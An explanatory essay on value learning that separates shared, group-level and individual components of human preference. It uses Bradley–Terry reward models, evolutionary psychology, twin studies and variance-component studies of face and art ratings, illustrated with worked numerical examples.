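# How much of human preference is shared, how much is individual, and what this means for value learning

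## What is meant by the shared and the personal part of a preference

Some of a person's preferences are shared by nearly everyone, some are common in one country or religion but rare elsewhere, and some are that person's alone. This distinction matters for value learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements so that an AI system can act on it. A system with many users can learn their common preferences from all of them together, but it has to learn what is particular to one user mostly from that user.

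Suppose an AI assistant has to arrange an evening in an unfamiliar city for Ana, whom it has just met. It can decide a lot without asking her. She will want a safe room, safe food and a safe way home, and she will take the cheaper of two identical rooms. If the assistant learns where she comes from, it can also guess, with less certainty, when she expects dinner or which meats she may avoid. But its knowledge of people in general only lets it estimate how likely she is to prefer a concert, a long walk by the river or a film in her room.

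The case can be written as a sum. Let utility be a number that stands for how much a person wants an option, with higher numbers for options she wants more. Then, for Ana and any option:

utility = shared part + group part + personal part

The shared part of a preference is the same for nearly everyone in the population a researcher studies. The group part is common to a culture, country or other group but not to everyone. The personal part is a person's stable departure from the other two. Answers to questions also contain noise, which is variation in a person's answers to the same question that reflects no stable preference. The person may be tired, misread the question or tap the wrong button.

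The boundary between the group part and the personal part of a preference depends on how finely the researcher divides people into groups. If the researcher divides Ana's compatriots by age and then by town, some of what counted as personal becomes a group difference. Taylor Sorensen, in a dissertation on aligning AI with diverse values, writes that preferences vary within and between individuals, groups and societies, but that most alignment work has assumed they are monolithic.

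### Preferences, values and value learning

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, so Ana can prefer the concert even if it isn't better in any impersonal sense. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas calling something "good" evaluates it by itself. Utility summarizes such rankings numerically. Economists once took utility to measure pleasure. In the later approach of Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, preferences are the starting point and the numbers only represent them.

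A value is harder to define. In ordinary use it is something a person cares about across many situations, such as honesty or the welfare of a child. A preference between two particular options may express a value or only a taste, such as a liking for salt. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) places values and preferences in a hierarchy, and objects that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots to give answers people prefer, treats a deep moral commitment and a surface preference in the same way. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) object to the "preferentist" approach, which defines values in terms of preferences, and argue that alignment should stop treating preferences as basic. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current training methods for treating preferences as homogeneous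 and static. The sum above does not treat preferences as homogeneous, since it has a term for each person, but it still treats them as largely static, because the personal part is by definition stable.

People disagree about how stable a person's values are. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, good enough that an AI system could maximise it and do better for people than they could do themselves. A reader objected that someone with different life experiences would end up with different values, so no amount of observation in simulated situations could yield one complete and consistent utility function. Shah answered that one could start from the person as they are now, with all their memories. He also granted that anyone who thinks new experiences make a different person has good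 reason to doubt every framework built on a true human utility function. The worry is mild for Ana's evening, since her tastes only have to hold until the evening is over. It grows when a system acts on what it has learned for longer or with more power.

### From reward to choice

Chatbot developers commonly collect pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the one they prefer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may be confident about which of two answers is better without knowing whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1. Developers then use the picks to fit a reward model, which scores answers so that preferred ones score higher. The standard link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which began as a way of matching players in games, according to Sun and Shen's *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*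 (2024).

The model gives each option a strength, a positive number p, and sets the probability that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) then rewrites each strength as e raised to the power r, where r is the reward, and the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a large difference gives a probability near 0 or 1.

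Suppose that after a day's travel, people in general favour the film over the concert by 1 unit of reward, people from Ana's country favour the concert by 0.5 units more than people in general do, and Ana favours it by a further 1.5. The difference in favour of the concert is −1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that she picks it. If an assistant uses only the shared part, the difference is −1 and the predicted probability is 0.27. Including the effect of her country raises the prediction to 0.38, so the assistant still books the film.

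The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for noise in a person's choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by assuming that each option has a score that fluctuates, that the judge picks the option with the higher score, and that the difference between the two scores follows a logistic distribution centred on the difference in reward. So Ana picks the film about one time in four even though her preference for the concert is stable. The derivation also implies that reward has no natural unit, so someone with strong preferences who answers carelessly can produce the same pattern of choices as someone with mild preferences who answers carefully.

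Because only the difference in reward matters, anything that adds equally to both options cancels out. If all three evenings are safe, Ana's wish to avoid harm, however strong, raises the reward of each by the same amount and so does not affect her choices among them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the standard model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only differences in that number matter, and comparisons are independent of one another and unaffected by who is judging. People sometimes violate transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who prefers one box of ornaments to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and no assignment of rewards can fit those preferences. The assumption that it doesn't matter who is judging is the most important here, because it removes the personal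 part of preference by using one reward function for everybody.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a simple example in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another user has the opposite preference. A reward model fitted to both gives the two answers nearly equal scores, which suits neither user. If the first user favours the formal answer by 2 units and the second favours the casual one by 2, each chooses their preferred answer 88 per cent of the time, and the pooled data show an even split. Two indifferent users would produce the same split. A researcher can tell the cases apart only by recording who made each choice and asking the same person more than once. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen et al., 2025) observes that machine learning has traditionally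 skipped this step, looking for one correct label and treating disagreement between judges as noise.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, restore the missing term. Their model scores an answer along a few directions, and each user's weights on those directions are the sum of a population term and that user's deviation from it. Setting every deviation to zero leaves only the population term, so the change in accuracy measures how much the personal terms contribute. The model has no group term, so preferences that people in one country share with each other but not with the rest of the world are counted as individual deviations.

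### Two senses of "shared"

The claim that humans share most of their values can mean two things, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the other.

One way to judge how much humans share is to compare them with all possible minds. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of minds that could exist. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, he writes, because we judge by the range of existing humans, but in the wider space they are close together. An artificial mind, by contrast, could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), also draws all of humanity as a "tiny little dot" and gives an evolutionary reason: members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ too much. Neither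 author says how to measure distance in this space. Bostrom's main evidence that Arendt and Hill are close is that their brains are alike, and he concedes in a footnote that differences that look small can greatly affect how a mind functions. Still, almost any measure would place two humans close together compared with a mind that only wants to count sand.

The other comparison is among humans only, and it usually uses variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Geneticists split a trait's variance by source and report each source as a fraction of the total, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* explains. These fractions are easy to misread because they describe only differences between people. The philosopher Ned Block gives the example of fingers in *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (1996). Genes cause nearly everyone to have five, yet the heritability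 of finger number is almost certainly very low, because most of the differences come from accidents and from problems before birth. Likewise, a wish that everyone has to the same degree, such as the wish not to be burned, explains none of the differences between people.

Some invented ratings, on a scale from −100 to 100, show how both claims can be true of the same people. Ben and Chen now join Ana, and the last column gives the ratings of Bostrom's sand-counter. Twenty points correspond to one unit of reward in the earlier example.

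| Option | Ana | Ben | Chen | Average of the three people | Sand-counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being badly burned | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Three days without water | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| One more grain of sand counted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Concert | 30 | −10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Long walk | 20 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Film at home | 10 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

Over the six rows, any two of the people differ by 13 points on average, while each of them differs from the sand-counter by 60 or more. The shared part, which is the variance among the six averages, makes up 96 per cent of the variance in all the people's ratings. Among the three evenings alone, the shared part falls to 20 per cent, and each person has a different favourite. An assistant that goes by the averages recommends the film to everyone, though Chen ranks it first, Ben second and Ana last. It correctly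 predicts every choice between a disaster and an evening, but only four of the nine choices between two evenings.

People's wishes were the same in both calculations and only the list of options changed, so a percentage for the shared part means little unless one knows what the researchers asked about. Researchers seldom ask about things on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether they would like to be burned. They ask about things on which people might disagree, and that alone lowers the measured share. The invented ratings also contain no noise. In real data, the remaining 80 per cent would include noise as well as the group and personal parts, and a researcher who did not separate out the noise would conclude that people are more individual than they are.

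### What the split decides for alignment

A learner's prior is what it assumes about a person before seeing any evidence about them. The reference page *Value Learning* describes Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, in which a learner considers many possible sets of values and weighs them by their likelihood. The prior sets the initial weights. If humans form a small cluster, a prior that covers only that cluster excludes the sand-counter before Ana says anything, and her answers only need to show where in the cluster she is.

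Most present systems get such a prior from a pretrained model, which developers have trained on text or data from very many people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single number. A learner with no pretraining on other people and no built-in assumptions about humans would have to find out from Ana's own behaviour that she minds being burned, so she would have to do something that showed it.

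There is also more evidence about the shared part than about any one person's part. Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. All of the comparisons, tens of thousands in total, help estimate the shared part, but only a person's own couple of hundred are direct evidence of how that person differs from it. Adding users improves the estimate of the shared part but adds no comparisons from Ana. If most of what matters is shared, developers can do most of the work of value learning once, for everybody. If much of it is personal, they have to learn each new user's preferences separately, and a system with too little evidence will either give Ana the average evening or mistake her slips for tastes.

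Differences between people can matter a great deal even when they account for little of the variance in preferences. People differ, for example, on whether to continue a painful treatment near the end of life, and an assistant that followed the average preference would seriously harm some of them. Some personal preferences, though, are ones that others have good reason not to want served. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* discusses a proposal called "personalisation within bounds", which lets users adjust a model to their liking as long as they do not break certain community rules or values. To build this, a developer has to know which preferences set the bounds and which are left to the user. Ordinary RLHF data, in which every judgement counts equally, do not contain this distinction.

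## Why people's values are alike and why they differ

Ana, Ben and Chen all hate being burned, but each has a different favourite way to spend an evening. Evolution explains much of the agreement and, along with experience and culture, helps explain the differences.

### Why complex mental machinery is nearly universal

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, try to explain how people can vary enormously in their genes yet seem to have one human nature. They start from complex adaptations, such as the eye, which natural selection has built from many interdependent parts. Building one takes many genes working together, often hundreds or thousands. But each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, which breaks up combinations that worked well in the parents. If the genes for eyes differed widely from person to person,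 most children would inherit parts that didn't fit together. A complex adaptation can therefore last only if nearly everyone carries the genes for it. Tooby and Cosmides see no reason why this should be less true of mental mechanisms, such as those for finding food or cooperating, than of bodily organs.

Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates the argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* with a hypothetical adaptation that needs six genes. If each gene occurs independently in 10 per cent of people, the chance that one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

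The example also shows why such genes would stay rare. Someone who carries one of them benefits only if they also have the other five, which happens in 1 case in 100,000. If the complete adaptation gave people 10 per cent more children, carrying any one of the genes would on average add 0.0001 per cent, which is too little for natural selection to act on. If 90 per cent of people had each gene, a carrier would have the other five 59 per cent of the time, and the average advantage would rise to about 6 per cent. The one person in a million who has all six rare genes could not easily pass the adaptation on, either. If they have a single copy of each gene and their partner has none, a child inherits all six with a probability of 1 in 64.

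Complex adaptations have to evolve gene by gene. Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself. Once nearly everyone has A, a gene B that depends on A becomes useful too, and after B, C and D have spread, a change to A would probably break them. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected, correctly, that B can start to spread when only 20 per cent of people have A, provided B does no harm without it. Selection for B is then a fifth as strong as it would be if everyone had A. But if A is useful, it keeps spreading too, so everyone ends up with both genes, and with the same machinery, unless something holds A at 20 per cent.

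The argument gives good grounds for thinking that people have the same mental machinery in outline, but it doesn't show that they want the same things. Yudkowsky cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes telling stories, making promises and becoming sexually jealous. These are general capacities and tendencies, so an anthropologist who met a newly discovered people could be sure that they told stories but would still have to find out which ones. Another reader suspected that Yudkowsky was preparing to argue for a single human morality, and objected that what all humans share can't settle a dispute between two of them. Yudkowsky answered that this was not the essay's purpose.

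### What genes can still vary

Frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait is more useful the rarer it is, could hold a gene at 20 per cent. The standard example has "hawks", who escalate fights, and "doves", who back down. A hawk among doves wins almost every dispute without getting hurt, but a hawk among hawks is hurt so often that a dove does better. Neither type can take over, so both persist. One of Yudkowsky's critics suggested that humanity contains many uncommon personality types of this kind, each playing its own strategy against the rest. If so, natural selection would maintain differences in motives between people.

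Tooby and Cosmides accept that such strategies may exist, but they deny that hawks and doves could each have their own large set of genes, because reproduction would scramble the sets. Everyone would need the instructions for both types, and a single gene could then act as a switch between them. Sex works this way in humans, where a gene on the Y chromosome selects one of two developmental programs that everybody carries. In alligators, the temperature of the egg selects the program. For personality, Tooby and Cosmides expect that a cue from the environment would usually work better than a genetic switch, though they don't rule out genetic switches. An environmental cue lets a person become aggressive where others exploit the timid and peaceful where others punish aggression. The universality argument also allows for mutations that disable a mechanism, so a few people may lack an emotion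 that nearly everyone else has.

Most genetic differences are differences of degree. Everyone has a stomach, but stomachs vary in size and acidity. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that everyone may similarly have a mechanism that regulates aggression, but that some people are more easily provoked. They compare the effect to giving everyone the same brain and then making 10,000 microscopic lesions in random places. They argue that selection hasn't removed this variation because parasites adapt to their hosts' proteins, so having different proteins from one's neighbours helps protect against disease. Their analogy is three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The houses seem identical to the people living in them, but termites from the wooden house can't move into the others.

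People who share the same drives can still make opposite choices if they weight those drives differently. Suppose Ana and Chen both like novelty and rest. A concert offers 3 units of novelty and no rest, and a film offers 1 unit of novelty and 2 of rest. If Ana gives novelty twice the weight of rest, the concert scores 6 for her and the film 4, so she chooses the concert. If Chen gives rest twice the weight of novelty, the concert scores 3 for him and the film 5, so he chooses the film.

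Whole populations could also differ in degree. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (Sotala, 2010) summarises *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, in which Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending grant that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving Africa, but argue that minor ones can spread quickly and have large effects. Some 7,000 to 8,000 years ago, nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene for digesting milk as an adult, and about 80 per cent of people there have it now. A Russian breeder turned wild foxes into friendly ones in forty years.

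These examples are weaker evidence about human minds than the book's argument requires. The breeder chose which foxes would mate, which is far stronger selection than people have undergone. Tolerance of milk depends on one gene, and Tooby and Cosmides already list it among the local adaptations that their theory permits. They even think it unlikely that the best threshold for anger is the same everywhere. They cite the finding that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local groups as evidence against deep differences between populations. The book counters that about 70 per cent of genetic variation among dogs also lies within breeds, yet breeds behave very differently.

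The 85 per cent figure can't settle whether two populations differ genetically in a mental trait. Suppose 100 genes each have a version that slightly raises some trait, and each of these versions has a frequency of 55 per cent in one population and 45 per cent in another. Only 1 per cent of the variation in each gene lies between the populations, but their genetic averages for the trait are nearly three standard deviations apart if all the differences point the same way. If the differences point in random directions, the typical gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. So anyone who claims that two populations differ genetically in a mental trait has to show that selection pushed many genes in one direction. The book's claims of such differences are contested, and culture is an obvious rival explanation.

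### Shared drives and learned values

Even two people with identical genes would come to want different things if they led different lives. In Tooby and Cosmides's account, a person's innate psychology takes in information from the environment and produces their manifest psychology, the traits and behaviour that anyone can observe. They argue that a theory of learning always presupposes something innate. For example, if a girl learns how women behave by watching her parents, something in her must already make her copy her mother more than her father, and that tendency can't itself have come from copying.

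This innate part includes drives toward specific goals such as eating, drinking and mating, which have separate circuits in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Genes can connect these circuits to signals that arrive in the same form in every infant, such as sugar on the tongue or pain in the skin. It is harder to see how genes could connect a circuit to the idea of a fair wage. A child has to learn that idea, and how the brain represents it depends on the child's experience, so there is no fixed target for the connection. Some alignment researchers therefore think that the genome supplies fairly crude drives and a learning process, and that experience attaches the drives to everything else a person comes to value.

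Two children may share a drive to be admired, but one wins admiration by playing the violin and the other by winning fights. Years later, the first practises alone and would give up a lot for a better instrument, while the second has no desire for a violin. On this account, the drive to be admired belongs to the shared part of their preferences, and the love of the violin belongs to the personal part, or to the group part if everyone in town plays.

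This view seems to conflict with some of what Tooby and Cosmides propose. They think people probably have an innate mechanism for sexual jealousy, including procedures that look for evidence of infidelity. But infidelity is an abstract social situation, not a sensation like sweetness. Either genes can encode a way to recognize such situations, or jealousy develops from simpler signals, such as the loss of a partner's attention. The more specific the innate mechanisms are, the more a value-learning system can assume about a person it has never met. Under either explanation, the same mechanism can produce lasting differences between people. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that a man who is less attractive than his wife may become jealous more easily than other men, and that someone who never has cause for jealousy may never feel it.

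Culture can produce larger differences than genes can, and can produce them all at once. Yudkowsky, replying to a reader, agreed that his principle does not apply to human artefacts and ideas, because people can change many parts of a design together. A religion or a legal code is also complex, with interdependent parts, but parents can teach it whole, whereas they can't pass on a whole set of genes. Two neighbouring peoples can therefore have moral codes that differ throughout, even though their brains have the same design.

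### What twins show about the differences

Twin studies are the usual way to estimate how much genes contribute to the differences between people. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the gene variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins resemble each other in their attitudes more than fraternal twins do, genes are a likely reason.

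The simplest version splits the variance of a trait into three fractions that add up to 1. Let a be the fraction due to genes, c the fraction due to the environment that twins share, such as their parents' home, and e the fraction due to everything that makes twins in one home differ. Then

correlation between identical twins = a + c

correlation between fraternal twins = a/2 + c

Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives a, the heritability. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some scale of political attitudes and fraternal twins at 0.4. Then a is 0.4, c is 0.2 and e is 0.4.

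The fraction e includes noise as well as the lasting effects of separate experience. If a quarter of the variance in these answers comes from people answering carelessly or differently from one day to the next, only 0.15 of the 0.4 reflects those lasting effects. Genes then account for 53 per cent of the stable variance, compared with 40 per cent of all the variance. A researcher who ignores noise will underestimate the effects of both genes and upbringing, and overestimate the effect of the twins' separate experiences.

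The method also assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait, and that the twins' parents didn't choose each other for it. But spouses often resemble each other in politics. Their fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant gene variants, so the formula counts some of the effect of genes as an effect of the home.

Researchers using such methods have generally found moderate heritability for political attitudes and have tended to find less for economic preferences, such as willingness to take risks or give money away. Growing up in the same home usually explains less of the difference in adults' attitudes than genes do. Loyalty to a particular party is a well-known exception, and children seem to pick it up largely from their parents.

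Attitudes can be partly heritable without there being a gene for an opinion about taxes, because people born with a quicker temper or a stronger dislike of uncertainty may find different arguments convincing and choose different friends. A drive that everyone has to an equal degree would have a heritability of zero, for the same reason that finger number has a low one. Tooby and Cosmides expect high heritability to be a sign that a trait is not an adaptation, since selection tends to reduce genetic variation in traits that matter for survival. A twin study within one country can't measure differences between countries, because all the twins grew up in the same one. Most twin evidence therefore bears only on the personal part of preference and on groups within a country.

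### How deep the disagreements go

Two people can share a drive and still be unable to both satisfy it. Suppose Ben and Chen both want to be the best violinist in town. No outcome satisfies both of them, because each wants the top position for himself. If Ben wanted only to play well, Chen's success wouldn't stop him from getting what he wants. One can argue from such cases that human values differ about as much as values can, since one person may want exactly what another wants to prevent, and no AI system could give everyone what they want. The usual reply is that people seldom insist on the maximum. For example, they look for the best partner they think they can get and then stop looking. That leaves room for compromise, though not much when only one person can have what several want.

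Disagreements about values may also be shallower than they sound. Someone who says a government should help only its own citizens may still support a rescue mission after a tsunami abroad. Someone who says all human beings count equally will rarely propose closing a health programme for the poor at home to pay for clinics in Africa, where the money would do more good. Both seem to have instincts to favour people close to them and to help strangers, in somewhat different proportions, and each has turned the stronger one into a principle. American liberals and conservatives have both changed their views on immigration considerably within about a decade, which would be strange if those views rested on fixed and opposed values. *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018) treats many such disagreements as differences in the rules of thumb people have adopted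 for hard questions about how to act and whom to punish.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The second shows that the principles people state are a poor guide to their values, but it doesn't apply to the conflict between Ben and Chen, who would both still want first place if they agreed on every principle. People who share both instincts in different proportions will also want different figures when a government sets its foreign aid budget. The second argument is stronger against the idea that political camps have separate sets of values. Two friends who vote alike on everything may still disagree, after a dozen conversations, about whether it is good to bring additional happy people into existence, so an assistant couldn't infer Ana's answer to that question from how she votes.

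It is also hard to tell which regularities in a person's behaviour are values. *Ethics is not geometry* points out that anyone who searches all of human behaviour for values will often be unable to say whether a habit of thought is a bias or a preference. If Ana always picks the unusual option, she may love novelty or overrate it. A measure of how much people agree will depend on how the researcher classifies such cases.

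### Which part an AI system should learn

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, avoids present disagreement by having an AI system predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and "had grown up farther together". The system would then act only on the wishes that converge. This assumes that enough wishes would converge to guide a powerful system, though not that everyone would agree about everything.

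Whether reflection makes people's values more alike depends on what drives it. If each round of reflection multiplies the difference between two people by some number k, then with k at 0.5, ten rounds reduce a difference of 2 units to about 0.002. With k at 1, the difference stays at 2, and with k at 1.1, it grows to more than 5. Shared mental machinery is a reason to expect k below 1, because the same arguments would tend to move everybody. But people also reflect with the values they have learned, and these may decide which arguments move them. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* lists considerations on both sides. Values that agree in ordinary life may diverge when people push them to extremes. But human brains are very similar, people have converged a good deal on morality even in conditions far from those in which they evolved, and many preferences concern only one's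 own life, so people can simply let one another differ. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a series of essays on otherness and control, notes that the usual reasons for distrusting the values an AI system would reach on reflection begin to apply to other human beings too. None of these considerations provides an estimate of k.

Dearnaley, in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, doubts that anyone can know whether the extrapolation converges, or whether it converges to one result. He proposes a different target, defining "human values" as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes humans prefer. These include a sense of fairness and a liking for flowers, parks and temperatures around 75°F. He says they don't amount to a utility function, only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others. Killing all the humans ranks as bad, but the ordering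 doesn't determine how to balance individual freedom against social cohesion, and many different utility functions are compatible with it.

Suppose a system uses the invented ratings of Ana, Ben and Chen, and ranks one option above another only if all three people do. This partial ordering places each of the three evenings above being burned and above three days without water. It doesn't rank the evenings against each other, because the three people disagree about every pair. The system could therefore use the ordering to avoid those harms to Ana, but not to choose an evening for her.

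Dearnaley's critics also object that a system that learned evolved values might learn to be partisan, because evolution gave people loyalty to their own tribe along with fairness, and concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley replies that in a connected world with nuclear weapons it makes sense to count the whole species as the tribe. That may be right, but it is a judgement about what people should do with their instincts, and it doesn't follow from the instincts themselves. He faces the same difficulty with sugar, which people evolved to love and which now harms them, and there he resorts to something like coherent extrapolated volition. He also concedes that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of plausible stories that are hard to test, which makes it a slow way to find out which values people share.

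In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that systems should learn the part that Dearnaley's definition omits. She objects that a single pooled reward serves an "average user" who represents no real person particularly well. She accepts that personalised models may manipulate people, enclose them in filter bubbles or fix their present values in place. Her remedy is again personalisation within limits, in this case safety constraints that apply to everyone.

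For many decisions the two proposals fit together. A system could use something like Dearnaley's shared values to set the bounds and Ana's own preferences to choose the evening. This division is not enough when one person's preferences affect somebody else. If Ben wants a neighbourhood that is quiet after nine and Chen wants to practise the violin at ten, the shared values don't rank the outcomes. Even a system that has learned both men's preferences perfectly still needs a rule for whose preference counts and how much. Dearnaley proposes that every member of society counts equally, which he bases on the evolved sense of fairness. But people who accept equal treatment can still disagree about whether it means equal hours of quiet or an equal chance to be satisfied.

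## How much agreement there is when it is measured

Evolution and culture give reasons to expect both agreement and difference between people, but not how much of each. To measure that, researchers ask many people to judge the same items and then split the variance in their answers by source. Most of the careful studies use faces, photographs or artworks, because a person can rate dozens of them in one sitting and then rate them all again. Surveys of values and ratings of chatbot answers are closer to the preferences an AI system needs to learn, but their organisers rarely ask anyone the same question twice.

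### Splitting ratings into parts

Variance component analysis treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item + person + person-by-item + noise

The item term is how much higher or lower people in general rate this item than the others, and its variance measures the shared part of preference. The person term is how generous this rater is with high scores. The person-by-item term is how much more or less this rater likes the item than we would expect from its popularity and the rater's generosity. It contains the personal part of preference and, unless the researcher adds a term for groups, the group part too. The rest of the rating is noise.

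Suppose Ana and Chen rate two paintings from 1 to 10, and do so again a week later.

| Rater and painting | First round | Second round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, harbour | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Ana, portrait | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Chen, harbour | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Chen, portrait | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The average of all the ratings is 5. The harbour averages 6 and the portrait 4, so the item effect is 1 point up or down. Ana averages 6 and Chen 4, so the person effect is also 1 point. From these two effects one would expect Ana to give the harbour 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, but she gives it 9, which is 2 points more. The other three averages also miss their expected values by 2 points, so the person-by-item effect is 2. Finally, each single rating lies 1 point from its average, and that is noise. Squaring the effects gives variances of 1 for item, 1 for person, 4 for person-by-item and 1 for noise. (A real analysis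 would also correct for the noise that remains in an average of only two ratings.)

If Ana and Chen had rated the paintings only once, nobody could have separated taste from noise, because a single round always measures the sum of the two. The same arithmetic gives a person-by-item effect of 3 and a variance of 9 for the first round alone, and an effect of 1 and a variance of 1 for the second round alone. The two variances average 5, of which 4 is personal taste and 1 is noise.

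Researchers disagree about whether the person term counts as taste. Ana may enjoy paintings more than Chen does, or she may just use the top of the scale more freely. Either way, the term raises her scores for all paintings equally, so it doesn't affect which of two paintings an assistant should choose for her. It cancels out, as any such constant does in the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers therefore often leave it out and report the shared part as item / (item + person-by-item), which in the example is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent.

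These estimates need a lot of data. Simulations with several hundred thousand artificial datasets suggest that about 60 raters and 30 items give reasonable precision. Psychology studies usually have people rate each item twice, which is often not enough. When 19 students rated the beauty of 66 faces in ten rounds, the shared part came to about half. Using only two of those rounds could have given anything from 39 to 62 per cent, depending on which two. The estimates settled after about six rounds.

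### Faces, objects and random patterns

An online experiment with 124 participants shows that the balance between shared and individual preference can vary with what people rate. One group rated the beauty of 50 faces, another rated 50 computer-generated objects, and a third rated 50 grids of randomly coloured squares. Everyone rated their set twice. The table gives the average correlation between one person's two rounds of ratings, and between the ratings of two different people.

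| Items | Same person, two rounds | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Objects | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Random patterns | 0.07 | 0.00 |

People agreed somewhat about the faces. Their tastes in the objects were stable, but agreement between people averaged zero because some pairs of raters agreed and others had opposite tastes. With the random patterns, people could barely reproduce their own ratings. A single round of ratings would have shown no agreement on average about either the objects or the patterns, so a researcher could not have known from it that people had real preferences about the objects and almost none about the patterns.

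People agreed strongly when researchers asked how dangerous the same objects looked, so the objects themselves did not cause the participants' lack of agreement on the other question.

The type of question matters for faces too. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, found that shared variance exceeds individual variance when people judge how masculine a face is, and that the reverse holds when they judge how trustworthy it looks. Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022), in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, give early figures from this project, based on 99 people judging 120 faces with neutral expressions. The shared part was about 60 per cent of the variance for masculinity and femininity, and less than 4 per cent for trustworthiness. The individual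 part for trustworthiness was about 20 per cent, or 65 per cent including the person term, so people differed mostly in how trusting they were of faces in general. That general difference doesn't affect which of two faces a person finds more trustworthy. Without it, the shared part is about a sixth of the shared and individual variance combined.

Judgements of attractiveness fall in between. In a 2006 study that Albohn and his co-authors describe, Johannes Hönekopp had people rate the same faces twice, a week apart. The shared part was about 33 per cent of the variance and the individual part 26 per cent, or 45 per cent with the person term included. Shared taste therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the stable variance if the person term is left out, and somewhat less than half if it is included.

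These results seem to clash with the well-known finding that people all over the world agree about faces. Todorov, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Face evaluation*, review both. Average trustworthiness ratings from 11 world regions correlate with one another at between 0.71 and 0.96, yet features of the faces explain less than 10 per cent of the meaningful variance in individual ratings. Both can be true because averaging removes individual taste along with noise. If the ratings of two people correlate at r, the average ratings of two separate groups of n people correlate at

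n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at only 0.1 and 100 people in each group, the averages correlate at 0.92. For the same reason, a reward model fitted to the pooled judgements of thousands of people can be nearly identical to one fitted to thousands of others, and still predict any one person's preferences poorly.

The best evidence that the individual part is real, rather than an artefact of the method, is that it helps to predict new ratings. Todorov and his co-authors report that a model built from one participant's trustworthiness judgements predicts that participant's ratings of new faces better than a model built from other people's judgements does. For masculinity, the two kinds of model do equally well.

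But judging that a face looks masculine is closer to stating a fact about it than to expressing a preference. Two people can agree completely about which faces are masculine and still differ about which they like. Ratings of beauty are better evidence about preferences, and a large part of those ratings is individual.

### Photographs, landscapes and art

Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) measured the noise in ratings of beauty in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*. They asked 50 people to rate 75 photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes twice on a slider from 1 to 7. The difference between a person's two ratings of a photograph had a standard deviation of 0.91. Each rating adds its own noise to that difference, so the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.91/√2, or about 0.64 points.

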